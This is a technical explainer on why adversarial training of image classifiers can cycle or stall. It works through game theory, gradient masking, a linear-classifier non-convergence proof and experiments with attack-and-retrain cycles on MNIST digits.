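# Cycling and instability when defenders train against specific or learned attackers

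## The training game and how to recognize a cycle

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it becomes more robust. Among the best-known early results are those on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that limited changes to the pixels of handwritten digits led one kind of neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. After such a network was trained on altered images, its error under the same kind of attack fell to 17.9%. Researchers have since applied the idea to game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models.

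The defender is the model being trained. The attacker is whatever produces the harmful inputs, forces or moves, and it may be a short formula or a second neural network. Changes to the defender prompt changes in the attack, so training usually runs in rounds. The defender may become more robust each round, or it may lose an old defense each time it gains a new one. Telling these apart takes some game theory and careful measurement, because different failures can produce the same good-looking training log.

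### The objective

A classifier has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an input x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as

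$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, the attacker picks, for each input, the change δ from a permitted set S that raises the loss most. The expectation averages that worst loss over the data, and the defender picks the θ that minimizes this average. In image work, S usually lets each pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no permitted change can fool the classifier, which is a far stronger property than resisting one particular attack.

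The attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower, so the two play a zero-sum game. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe adversarial training as alternating moves in this game. In each round, the attacker finds the most damaging perturbations for the previous round's model, and the defender then finds the best model for those perturbations. In the formula, the defender picks θ expecting the attacker to respond to that choice, but in this procedure the defender responds to an existing attack without accounting for the next one.

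### Best responses and matching pennies

A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if each side plays one fixed strategy and mixed if at least one side randomizes. Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in every finite game, and von Neumann had proved the two-player zero-sum case in 1928 (Daskalakis, 2019, *Algorithmic Game Theory and Data Science*). The guarantee depends on allowing mixed strategies, because many finite games have no pure equilibrium.

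The smallest example is matching pennies. Each side shows heads or tails. The defender wins if the coins match, and the attacker wins if they differ. The table gives the defender's payoff, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that.

| | Attacker: heads | Attacker: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Defender: tails | −1 | +1 |

Suppose both start on heads and take turns playing the best response to the other's last move.

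1. The attacker switches to tails, and the defender's payoff drops to −1.
2. The defender switches to tails and is back at +1.
3. The attacker switches to heads, and the payoff drops again.
4. The defender switches to heads, which restores the starting position.

Each move is the best reply to the one before it, and the sequence never ends. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, trace the same four-step loop in a larger game with four moves per player.

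A defender that randomizes escapes the loop. If it shows heads with probability p, an attacker who knows p earns 2p − 1 by playing tails and 1 − 2p by playing heads, so the better of the two pays |2p − 1|. That is 1 for a defender who always shows the same face and 0 at p = ½. (The loop itself spends half its time on each face, so its average is the equilibrium strategy even though no single step of it is.)

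The defender's exploitability is |2p − 1|, the amount by which its payoff against a best-responding attacker falls below the game's equilibrium value of zero. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives this shortfall for one player as v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is the game's value, π is the player's strategy and b(π) is the best response to it. The paper then averages the shortfall over both players.

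The order of play also matters in matching pennies if only pure strategies are allowed, because the side that commits first gets −1 and the side that goes second gets +1 (Endriss, 2024, *Zero-Sum Games*). Once mixing is allowed, the order doesn't affect the value of the game. Releasing a classifier amounts to moving first. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, treat robustness as a leader-follower game for this reason, since a classifier's parameters are often public and an attacker can study them at leisure.

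If each side has finitely many strategies and a unique best response to each opposing move, alternating best responses must end in a repeating sequence, because the reply to a given move is always the same. If that sequence consists of a single pair of strategies, the pair is a pure equilibrium. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give the expected number of pure equilibria in a zero-sum game with n strategies per side and random payoffs as (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is 0.30 for three strategies and about one in 9,200 for ten. In large random games of this kind, alternating best responses therefore normally cycle forever.

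Pangallo and colleagues found that the share of cycles in a game predicted fairly well how often six learning rules, all more gradual than literal best response, failed to settle. However, they offer random games only as a baseline, and real training games are not random draws. Training can also fail to converge when a pure equilibrium exists, as Balcan and colleagues prove for a game in which a linear classifier is adversarially trained.

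### How the attacker finds its move

For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes little compute and is exact for a two-class linear model such as logistic regression. On a curved loss surface it may not be exact, because the slope can change between the starting point and the edge of the budget.

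Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step it recomputes the gradient, and if the input is outside the permitted set, it moves the input to the nearest permitted point. Attackers often run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. There could still be rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

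In their usual form, both methods are recomputed attacks. For each batch of training data, the program computes new perturbations against the current model, uses them once and discards them. Because this attacker keeps nothing from earlier batches, it cannot fall behind the defender or forget anything. But its method never changes, so a defender can learn to defeat that method without becoming robust. The defender also cannot anticipate how the attack will react to a change in the model's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent treats the perturbation as a constant.

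A persistent attacker has its own parameters and keeps them from one batch to the next. It may be an attack network, which turns a clean input into an attack in one pass, or an opponent in a game. It can learn attacks that no fixed formula would produce, but what it learned in earlier rounds can also make it less effective. Its attacks may still target an earlier version of the defender, or it may lose an attack that would work again now. Because the attacker and defender both carry over what they learned, they can keep adapting to each other in a cycle, as in matching pennies.

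The distinction is less clear when someone generates a large set of FGSM images, retrains the classifier on that set until it has fully adapted, and only then generates more. FGSM keeps no state between rounds, but the images stay fixed during each round, so the attacker and defender are again alternating best responses.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Imagine a log in which the attack's success rate falls every time the defender retrains. At least four different things could be going on.

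The training may be in a true cycle. The defender's fix for one weakness opens another, the attacker switches to the new one, and after some number of rounds the first weakness returns, along with the attack that exploited it. The sign of such a cycle is that the same weaknesses return in the same order.

Gradient masking looks better than cycling in the training log, but it can be worse. The attack's success rate falls and stays low because the model's gradients have become misleading. Harmful inputs still exist within the attack budget, but the attack steps in the wrong direction and misses them. This is not a cycle, because the attacker has stopped working, and the defender gains little from training against it.

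Forgetting is the decay of old defenses that training no longer exercises. A network trained for ten rounds on new attacks may fail against one from round two, just as it would lose any other skill missing from its recent data. Unlike a cycle, forgetting has no recurring order, and the current attacker need not be returning to the old attack. Keeping some old attacks in the training data can be enough to fix forgetting, if the network has the capacity for all the defenses at once. It may not be enough to fix a true cycle, because defending against one attack can expose the network to another.

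Finally, the defender may just be converging slowly. Losses in adversarial training fluctuate because the data change whenever the attack does, so a run that will eventually converge can look erratic for a long time.

### Three tests

The test that takes the least compute is to measure how far the parameters move between rounds. Balcan and colleagues tracked the length of the difference between consecutive weight vectors, ‖w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − w⁽ᵗ⁾‖. In a converging run it should shrink toward zero, whereas in a cycle it keeps returning to the same size. The measure is most informative for a linear model, where different weights generally mean a different classifier. A deep network's parameters can shift a lot without changing its behavior, and many training schedules reduce the step size, which makes the movement shrink whether or not the game is converging. A model with masked gradients would also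 pass the test, because its parameters have settled, though on a bad solution.

A stronger sign of a cycle is that old attacks become effective again. Checking for this requires saving a copy of each defender and attacker during training, then scoring every defender against every attacker to produce a cross-play table. In the invented example below, attacker 2 trained against defender 1, defender 2 then trained against attacker 2, and so on. The entries are the defender's error rates.

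| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Defender 2 | 30% | 5% | 80% |
| Defender 3 | 80% | 30% | 5% |

A training log shows only the diagonal, where each defender meets the attacker it has just trained against. The error there is 5% in all three rounds, so every round looks like a success. But the bottom left entry shows that attacker 1, which the first defender had beaten, causes 80% errors against defender 3 and is the best available reply to it. Each defender's error averaged across its row is about 38%, so two rounds of retraining did not lower the average error. If the three entries below the diagonal were 5% instead, the log would be identical, but the table would describe a defender that keeps each defense as it adds the next.

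Distinguishing a cycle from forgetting requires a table with more than three rounds, because with only three, both can produce a high number in that corner. In a longer table, a cycle appears as repeating diagonal stripes, while forgetting appears as results that generally worsen toward the older columns.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates for two networks, the original and an adversarially trained one, on attacks computed against each. The original network had an error of 89.4% on attacks computed against itself and 40.9% on attacks computed against the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network had errors of 19.6% and 17.9% on the same two sets. Its lower error on both sets indicates progress, at least against FGSM.

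A cross-play table contains only the attackers that training happened to produce, and they may all miss the same weakness. The remaining test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch. Timbers and colleagues explain that freezing one side turns the game into an ordinary learning problem, and the new attacker's score estimates the defender's exploitability. The results can differ sharply from head-to-head scores. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, one of their trained agents lost only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, but its exact exploitability was about 2.39, slightly worse than a random player's.

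Repeating the test on saved versions of a defender can show progress directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes new opponents trained against frozen copies of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a copy with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against more advanced copies. If Solly had only been replacing one weakness with another, later copies should have been about as easy to exploit as early ones.

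A new attacker must also use a different kind of attack to reveal gradient masking. Rerunning FGSM on a model whose gradients mislead FGSM will fail every time. After eighty rounds of retraining against FGSM, one of Hamm and Mehra's digit classifiers had an error of 13% under a fresh FGSM attack and 100% under a newly trained attack network with the same budget. This comparison exposes the weakness but does not by itself prove masking, since an attack network may find inputs that a single step would not reach even with accurate gradients.

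A successful attacker shows that the defender can be exploited, but a failed attacker is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the attacker may be a poor approximation of the best response. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) makes this point about its own tests. The gap can be large even in easy cases. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a poker program that calls every bet, and it found only 69% of the available winnings.

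They also suggest recording how much training the attacker needed. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability, but finding the losing line may take enormous effort. If each new version of a defender takes much longer to break than the one before, the defender is improving, even if a newly trained attacker eventually beats every version.

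## A linear classifier whose weights flip every round

Balcan and colleagues analyze a game simple enough to work through by hand, in which the defender is a linear classifier. Unlike matching pennies, the game has a pure equilibrium, and the classifier is robust there. But retraining the classifier against the latest attack may never reach that equilibrium.

### The game

Each input x is a list of numbers, called features, and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total, w·x. Balcan and colleagues assume that feature i has mean μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and that the features are independent within each class. The features can otherwise follow any distribution, whereas earlier analyses typically assumed Gaussian ones.

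The two sides play over the quantity

$$U(\delta, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The first part is the hinge loss, which is zero when the total has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and rises linearly as the total falls further short of that. The second part penalizes large weights, with a strength set by λ. The attacker chooses δ, which can change each feature by at most ε, to make U large, and the defender chooses w to make U small.

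For a linear classifier the attacker's best response has a closed form:

$$\delta(x,y) = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$$

If a feature has a positive weight, the attack lowers it by ε for class +1 and raises it by ε for class −1. For a negative weight the directions are reversed. The formula does not contain x, so every point in a class receives the same shift, and the two classes slide toward each other across the decision boundary. (Some points are so far on the correct side that their loss stays at zero under any permitted change. Other perturbations do equally well there, but the analysis of alternating play assumes the attacker uses the full shift everywhere.)

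Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means the attacker can move its class means to zero or past each other, and robust otherwise. The terms are older, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) made them common in work on neural networks. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based only on means is a simplification, and they give two examples. If the class means are 2.1ε apart, the feature counts as robust, although the attacker can make the two distributions overlap almost completely. Conversely, if two distributions have the same mean but very different shapes, the feature counts as non-robust, even if no permitted change could make them look alike.

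### Why the sign flips

If a feature has mean 0.01 and the budget is 0.02, the sign of its current weight alone determines what happens in the next round.

| Current weight | Shift applied to class +1 | Mean of class +1 after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Zero or negative |
| Negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | Zero or positive |
| Zero | 0 | +0.01 | Zero or positive |

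To see why the last column holds, suppose the attack has moved the mean in class +1 to −0.01 and retraining still gave the feature a positive weight. The feature would then push points toward the wrong class on average. Because it is independent of the other features and the hinge loss is convex, its random variation cannot offset this harm. Setting the weight to zero would therefore not raise the hinge loss and would reduce the penalty on large weights, so a positive weight cannot be optimal. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the second row.

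By contrast, if a robust feature has a mean of 0.05, an attack with the same budget on a positive weight only lowers the mean to 0.03, so the defender has no reason to reverse the weight's sign.

In the second row, the attack has widened the gap between the class means from 0.02 to 0.06, making the feature three times as informative. The extra information comes from the attack, whose direction depends on the true label. A defender that retrains fully on these data learns to rely on the attacker's shift. Once the weight changes sign, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, and what the defender learned now lowers its accuracy.

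### When the whole classifier fails to settle

A sign flip on one feature might not matter much if its weight were tiny. But each nonzero weight on a non-robust feature must reach or cross zero in the next round, so the classifier moves by at least the combined size of those weights:

$$\|w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

To prove that training does not converge, Balcan and colleagues need a case in which these weights stay large. They use one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many non-robust features, whose means are positive but below ε. Each non-robust feature only weakly predicts the label, but the defender can combine many of them into a better classifier than the robust feature alone.

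In the simplified version of their theorem, the budget is more than twice the mean of every non-robust feature. Let σ ≥ 1 be an upper bound on the standard deviations, and let m be the length of the vector of non-robust means, which grows as features are added. If

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{m} + \frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\sigma$$

then in every round the non-robust features hold at least a fixed share of the squared weight. That share is (1 − ε)² divided by (1 − ε)² + Σ(μⱼ + ε)², where the sum runs over the non-robust features.

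Adding non-robust features shrinks the middle term of the condition but not the last one, so λ must still be large. With p = 0.7 and σ = 1, for example, λ must exceed about 5.6 no matter how many of these features are added.

This implies that the weights cannot converge. If they did, their movement from round to round would shrink to zero, and so would the non-robust weights. Since those weights hold a fixed share of the total, the whole weight vector would also approach zero. This is impossible because a separate bound shows that the retrained vector always has some minimum length.

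The attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so there are finitely many attacks, and the defender has exactly one best response to each. Play that doesn't converge must therefore end in a true cycle, as in any such finite game, although cycles are not part of the theorem.

### A robust equilibrium that alternating play misses

In the equilibrium Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget but each non-robust feature only far enough to bring its class means to zero. In the numerical example, this takes 0.01 of the attacker's 0.02 budget. The non-robust feature then has the same mean in both classes, so by the argument above the defender's best weight for it is zero.

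The attacker also cannot gain by using a larger shift. Once the weight is zero, changing that feature doesn't affect the classifier's output, so every permitted shift gives the same loss. For robust features with nonzero weights, the attacker is already using the best permitted shift. The pair is therefore a pure equilibrium. The attacker doesn't need to randomize, because it can choose an intermediate shift.

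Alternating best responses do not lead to this attack. The attacker's best response to any nonzero weight is the full shift of 0.02. The half shift is a best response only when the weight is zero, and then it ties with every other shift. Under the formula above, an attacker facing a zero weight does not shift the feature. The feature's mean then returns to 0.01, which can give the defender a reason to use it again.

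Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of the game gives zero weight to non-robust features, and that all equilibria share the same classifier. The second proof is short. Suppose (δ₁, w₁) and (δ₂, w₂) are both equilibria. Then

$$U(\delta_2,w_1) \le U(\delta_1,w_1) \le U(\delta_1,w_2) \le U(\delta_2,w_2) \le U(\delta_2,w_1)$$

The first and third inequalities hold because each attack is a best response to its own classifier, and the second and fourth hold because each classifier is a best response to its own attack. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. Both classifiers therefore minimize the loss under attack δ₁. The penalty on squared weights makes that minimizer unique, so w₁ = w₂. The attacks can still differ on points and features where the attacker is indifferent.

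### Putting the attacker's reply into the loss

Since the attacker's best response has a formula, the defender can substitute it into the loss before minimizing:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attacker no longer appears in the problem, and the defender instead faces a penalty of ε for each unit of weight, whatever its sign. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training.

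In the running example, a unit of positive weight adds 0.01 to the average score for the correct class, but the attack subtracts 0.02. A unit of negative weight lowers the average score by 0.01, and the attack again subtracts 0.02. The defender does better with zero weight in both cases, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the minimizer gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The function the defender minimizes now stays the same from round to round. For a neural network, no exact formula for the attacker's reply is available, but a penalty term can approximate it.

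### The two experiments

Balcan and colleagues first tested the two methods on synthetic data with 2,000 dimensions. The robust feature matched the label with probability p = 0.7. The other features had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the budget was 0.02. The researchers trained for 50 rounds and measured robust accuracy exactly, as the share of points that no permitted change could push across the decision boundary.

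Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. A classifier that relies on the weak features gains an average of 0.01 per unit of weight from them, but an attacker can take away 0.02. The substituted objective gave about 70% on both measures, which a classifier can achieve using the robust feature alone. The weights also moved more steadily under the substituted objective than under alternating training, where their movement fluctuated.

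This experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not meet the conditions of the non-convergence theorem. It used λ = 0.01 and a budget of exactly twice the mean rather than more. Even under the fuller version of the condition, the other settings would require nearly 900,000 non-robust features. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the sign-flip result doesn't depend on them. It does assume that the defender retrains to the optimum in each round.

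The second experiment used real images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The classifier was again linear, and the defender took five gradient steps per round for 50 rounds. With a budget of 64/255 of the full brightness range, alternating training had about 20% robust accuracy at round 10, compared with around 80% for the substituted objective. Under alternating training, the classifier's weights kept moving by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as under the substituted objective.

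A larger perturbation budget lowered robust accuracy for both methods because it makes more features non-robust. At 96/255, the substituted objective still had around 50% robust accuracy, while alternating training had already fallen to zero. At 128/255, the substituted objective also fell to zero.

Balcan and colleagues then let the defender adapt more completely to each attack by increasing the number of gradient steps it took. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Alternating training's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three, while the substituted objective's rose slightly as the number of steps grew.

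### One small step per attack

The gradients explain the similarity at one step, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. For a point with positive hinge loss, leaving out the weight penalty that both methods share, the alternating and substituted losses have the same gradient at the start of a round, −yx + ε sign(w). The methods first differ at the second step, when the substituted loss uses the signs of the updated weights and the alternating method still uses an attack computed for the old ones. The harm to the defender comes from training on this outdated attack.

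In the running example, assume that the hinge loss is positive at every point, the small penalty on the weights is negligible, and the step size is η. If the program recomputes the attack before every step, a positive weight falls by 0.01η per step and a negative weight rises by 0.03η. The weight drifts toward zero and then stays within 0.03η of it. Its sign still flips, but smaller steps make the flips smaller. Full retraining instead moves the weight to the best value for the shifted data before the attacker responds.

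Ordinary PGD training of a neural network also takes one small defender step per fresh attack. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues apply to adversarial training. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss with parameters θ under perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the largest value of g over the permitted set S. The theorem requires that S be compact, which a bounded perturbation budget ensures, that g be differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient be continuous in θ and δ together. The slope of the worst-case loss in any direction h is then

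$$\phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\,\in\,\delta^*(\theta)} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where δ*(θ) is the set of worst attacks at θ. If there is only one worst attack, the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply the gradient of the ordinary loss at that attack. The defender can find the attack, treat it as fixed and take a step. As long as the step is small enough, it goes downhill on the worst-case loss even though the defender ignored how the attacker would react.

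But several attacks may tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that any one of them gives a descent direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false and that stepping against the gradient at an optimal attack can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

Volkan Cevher gives a one-line counterexample in lecture slides (Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*). Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0, where every δ is equally bad. A defender that picks δ = 1 there computes a gradient of 1 and moves θ below 0, which increases the worst-case loss. The original proof had shown that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient. On a smooth surface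 it would then fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

The substituted loss has the same kind of kink wherever a weight is zero, and the solution sets the non-robust weights to zero. This causes little trouble for a linear classifier because the worst-case loss is convex. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* explains that the gradient at any worst attack is then a subgradient, the slope of a flat surface that touches the loss at the current weights and lies nowhere above it. A single subgradient step may raise the loss, but a sequence of steps still converges to the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably.

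Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, work out how fast this happens for linear classifiers. They limit the length of each perturbation to α and assume that some classifier separates the training data with a margin γ (the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point) larger than α. For logistic regression with one gradient step per fresh attack, the worst-case loss falls roughly as (ln t)²/t, where t is the number of steps. Gradient descent without attacks also approaches the widest margin eventually, but can need exponentially many steps to reach a margin of α.

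They also study an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that adjusts its weights only when it misclassifies a point. If no input is longer than 1, the adversarial version makes at most ((1 + α)/(γ − α))² adjustments before it withstands every permitted attack on the training set. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the maximum is nine adjustments.

Full retraining does much worse in their analysis, for a different reason than in Balcan and colleagues' game. In each round, the defender switches to some linear classifier that fits the original data and every past attack. Charles and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed for a useful margin can grow exponentially with the number of features, even with only two training points. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many well-separated directions, and the defender can try them one at a time, fitting all the data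 so far but with only a tiny margin. The defender progresses very slowly but does not cycle, because the old attacks stay in the data. The bound assumes an unlucky choice of classifier in every round.

### How far this carries over to neural networks

The sign-flip result therefore applies to a defender that adapts fully to a fixed attack before the attacker moves again. It does not show that adversarial training always cycles, and Balcan and colleagues note that their assumption that both sides move optimally may not hold in practice.

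The guarantee for small steps is weaker in neural networks. Their worst-case loss is not convex, PGD may find only a local maximum, and common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on those points. They also argue that a local maximum is still the worst attack within some smaller region, so a step against it makes progress there. When attacks tie, this second argument relies on the same false corollary. Ties may be common, since Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

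In practice, training in small steps against fresh PGD attacks has made networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' larger network had 3.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack after ordinary training and 45.8% after PGD training. They also inspected two PGD-trained digit classifiers that had started from different random weights. In the first layer, both used only 3 of their 32 filters, each of which had become a simple brightness threshold that ignores small changes to dark pixels. This similarity suggests that training was settling, although inspecting the final networks cannot rule out cycling along the way.

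Latorre and colleagues tested whether a correct descent direction would help. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks with two standard components, ReLU units and batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

Other theoretical work avoids alternating play. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, bound the number of training iterations for two-layer networks, provided a linear classifier could separate the data. They also change the attacker's loss to guarantee that its PGD search converges. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025), return to linear classifiers but describe the minimizer of the worst-case loss directly, so they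 don't need to ask whether alternating play would reach it.

*AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct challenge to the linear result, objecting that features in deep networks depend on one another. This is a fair limit on the proof, but the MNIST experiment suggests that the effect also occurs with dependent features, since neighboring pixels in a digit are not independent.

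Xu and colleagues instead locate the cycles between batches of training data. The network may respond to an adversarial example in one batch much as it does to a clean example of another class in the next, so a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. Their method pairs each adversarial example with the most similar clean one and trains on both together. On CIFAR-10 it improved slightly on the method it builds on, raising clean accuracy from 82.25% to 83.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 48.33% to 48.58%. Batches also conflict in ordinary training, where small steps tend to average out the effect, so such conflicts alone do not establish a cycle.

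Other evidence fits the substituted objective better than it fits the sign flip. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. (Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.) The paper suggests that models drop these features because attacks easily flip them, which raises the training loss, and because they interfere with other features. It defines non-robust more loosely than Balcan and colleagues do, as highly sensitive to the attack, but the result matches their predicted equilibrium.

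Researchers also disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the attacker in standard training maximizes a smooth loss that is only an upper bound on the error rate. The attacker can increase this loss without causing any errors, and training on such attacks need not improve robustness. Cevher instead has the attacker maximize the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one, while the defender keeps its usual loss. In his CIFAR-10 experiments, this removed the late decline in robust accuracy that PGD training often shows. In the linear game with two classes, both objectives produce the same attack, because the shift that maximizes the hinge loss also does the most to push points across the boundary.

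## Eighty rounds of attack and retraining on digit images

In Balcan and colleagues' linear game, trouble arises because the defender adapts fully to one attack before the attacker moves again. Hamm and Mehra ran that schedule on a small convolutional network, a common design for images, that learned to read MNIST digits. In each of 80 rounds, they computed a new set of FGSM images against the current classifier, then retrained it on an equal mix of those images and clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had also given clean and attacked images equal weight, but they kept recomputing the attacks as the classifier changed.

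Pixel values in the experiment run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 equals 0.15 on the more common scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed.

In the early rounds, the classifier's error jumped between nearly 100% after each attack and nearly zero after each retraining. By the end, a new attack raised the error to around 50%, and retraining still brought it close to zero. Hamm and Mehra describe this as persistent oscillation. The swings do not prove that there is a cycle, because the error was measured alternately before and after the defender trained on each new attack. Any defender that isn't yet robust would show similar swings.

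### What the cross-play table shows

The better evidence is a partial cross-play table of error rates on test images. Attack 1 targets the undefended network, attack 2 targets defender 1, and so on. The paper's first version, from 2017, and its 2018 revision give different results for the same nominal budget of 0.3.

| Defender and attack | 2017 version | 2018 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 on attack 1 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
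| Defender 1 on attack 2 | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| Defender 2 on attack 2 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Defender 2 on attack 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Defender 80 on attack 1 | 33.5% | 35.2% |
| Defender 80 on a new attack against it | 44.2% | 4.3% |

The first four rows look like matching pennies. Defender 1 almost completely stops attack 1, but defender 2, one round later, has lost that defense. In the 2017 version, defender 2 misclassifies every image altered by attack 1, as a network with no defense does.

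Forgetting could produce the same four rows as a cycle. Defender 3's error on attack 1 would help distinguish the two, since it should be low if the defender had returned to its first answer and high if it had merely forgotten. Hamm and Mehra list only the first, second and last defenders, so the comparison isn't available.

Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since each retraining drops the previous round's attacks from the training set. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) trained classifiers on sequences of different attacks and found that plain retraining consistently lost the earlier defenses, whatever the length or order of the sequence. This could happen even when the attacks in a sequence differed only in their budget. Later experiments kept the old attacks in the training set.

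The fifth row is evidence against a pure two-step cycle. Defender 2 failed on nearly all of the attacks from round 1, but defender 80 fails on only about a third of them. In the 2017 version, its error on attack 2 was 27.3%. Between rounds 2 and 80, the classifier became less vulnerable to attacks it was no longer trained on. The attacks also changed. Attack 2 fooled the undefended network 88.1% of the time, compared with only 35.5% for attack 80.

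Mądry and colleagues trained a fairly robust convolutional network on the same digits by using fresh PGD attacks at every step. Its error was 10.7% under their strongest PGD test, at twice the budget used here. By contrast, 80 rounds of full retraining did not produce a classifier that was robust even to the attack from round 1.

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) ran 20 rounds of attack and retraining with a learned attack. In each round, retraining defeated nearly all of the current attack's images, but the success of new attacks fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, and eventually leveled off.

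### Low error against a weak attack

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret because its two entries differ by a factor of ten, and the revised paper's separate comparison with attack networks lists a third error rate for the same classifier. Even if the 4.3% is right, it is poor evidence of robustness, because the same defender has an error of 35.2% on images made 80 rounds earlier to attack a different network. An attacker that can use the defender's own gradients should do at least as much damage as one that can't. In the revised paper, the old attack caused an error of 68.8% at a budget of 0.4.

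The 2017 version has the same anomaly at three of its four budgets. For each budget, Hamm and Mehra trained a separate sequence of classifiers and tested the 80th.

| Budget | Defender 80's error on a new FGSM attack | Its error on attack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 43.9% |

The error on new attacks falls steadily as the budget doubles. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a truly robust classifier should make more errors as the budget grows. The natural explanation is that training with a larger budget disabled FGSM more thoroughly, an effect called gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also found on MNIST that adversarially trained classifiers made more errors on attacks computed on other models than on one-step attacks computed on the classifiers themselves.

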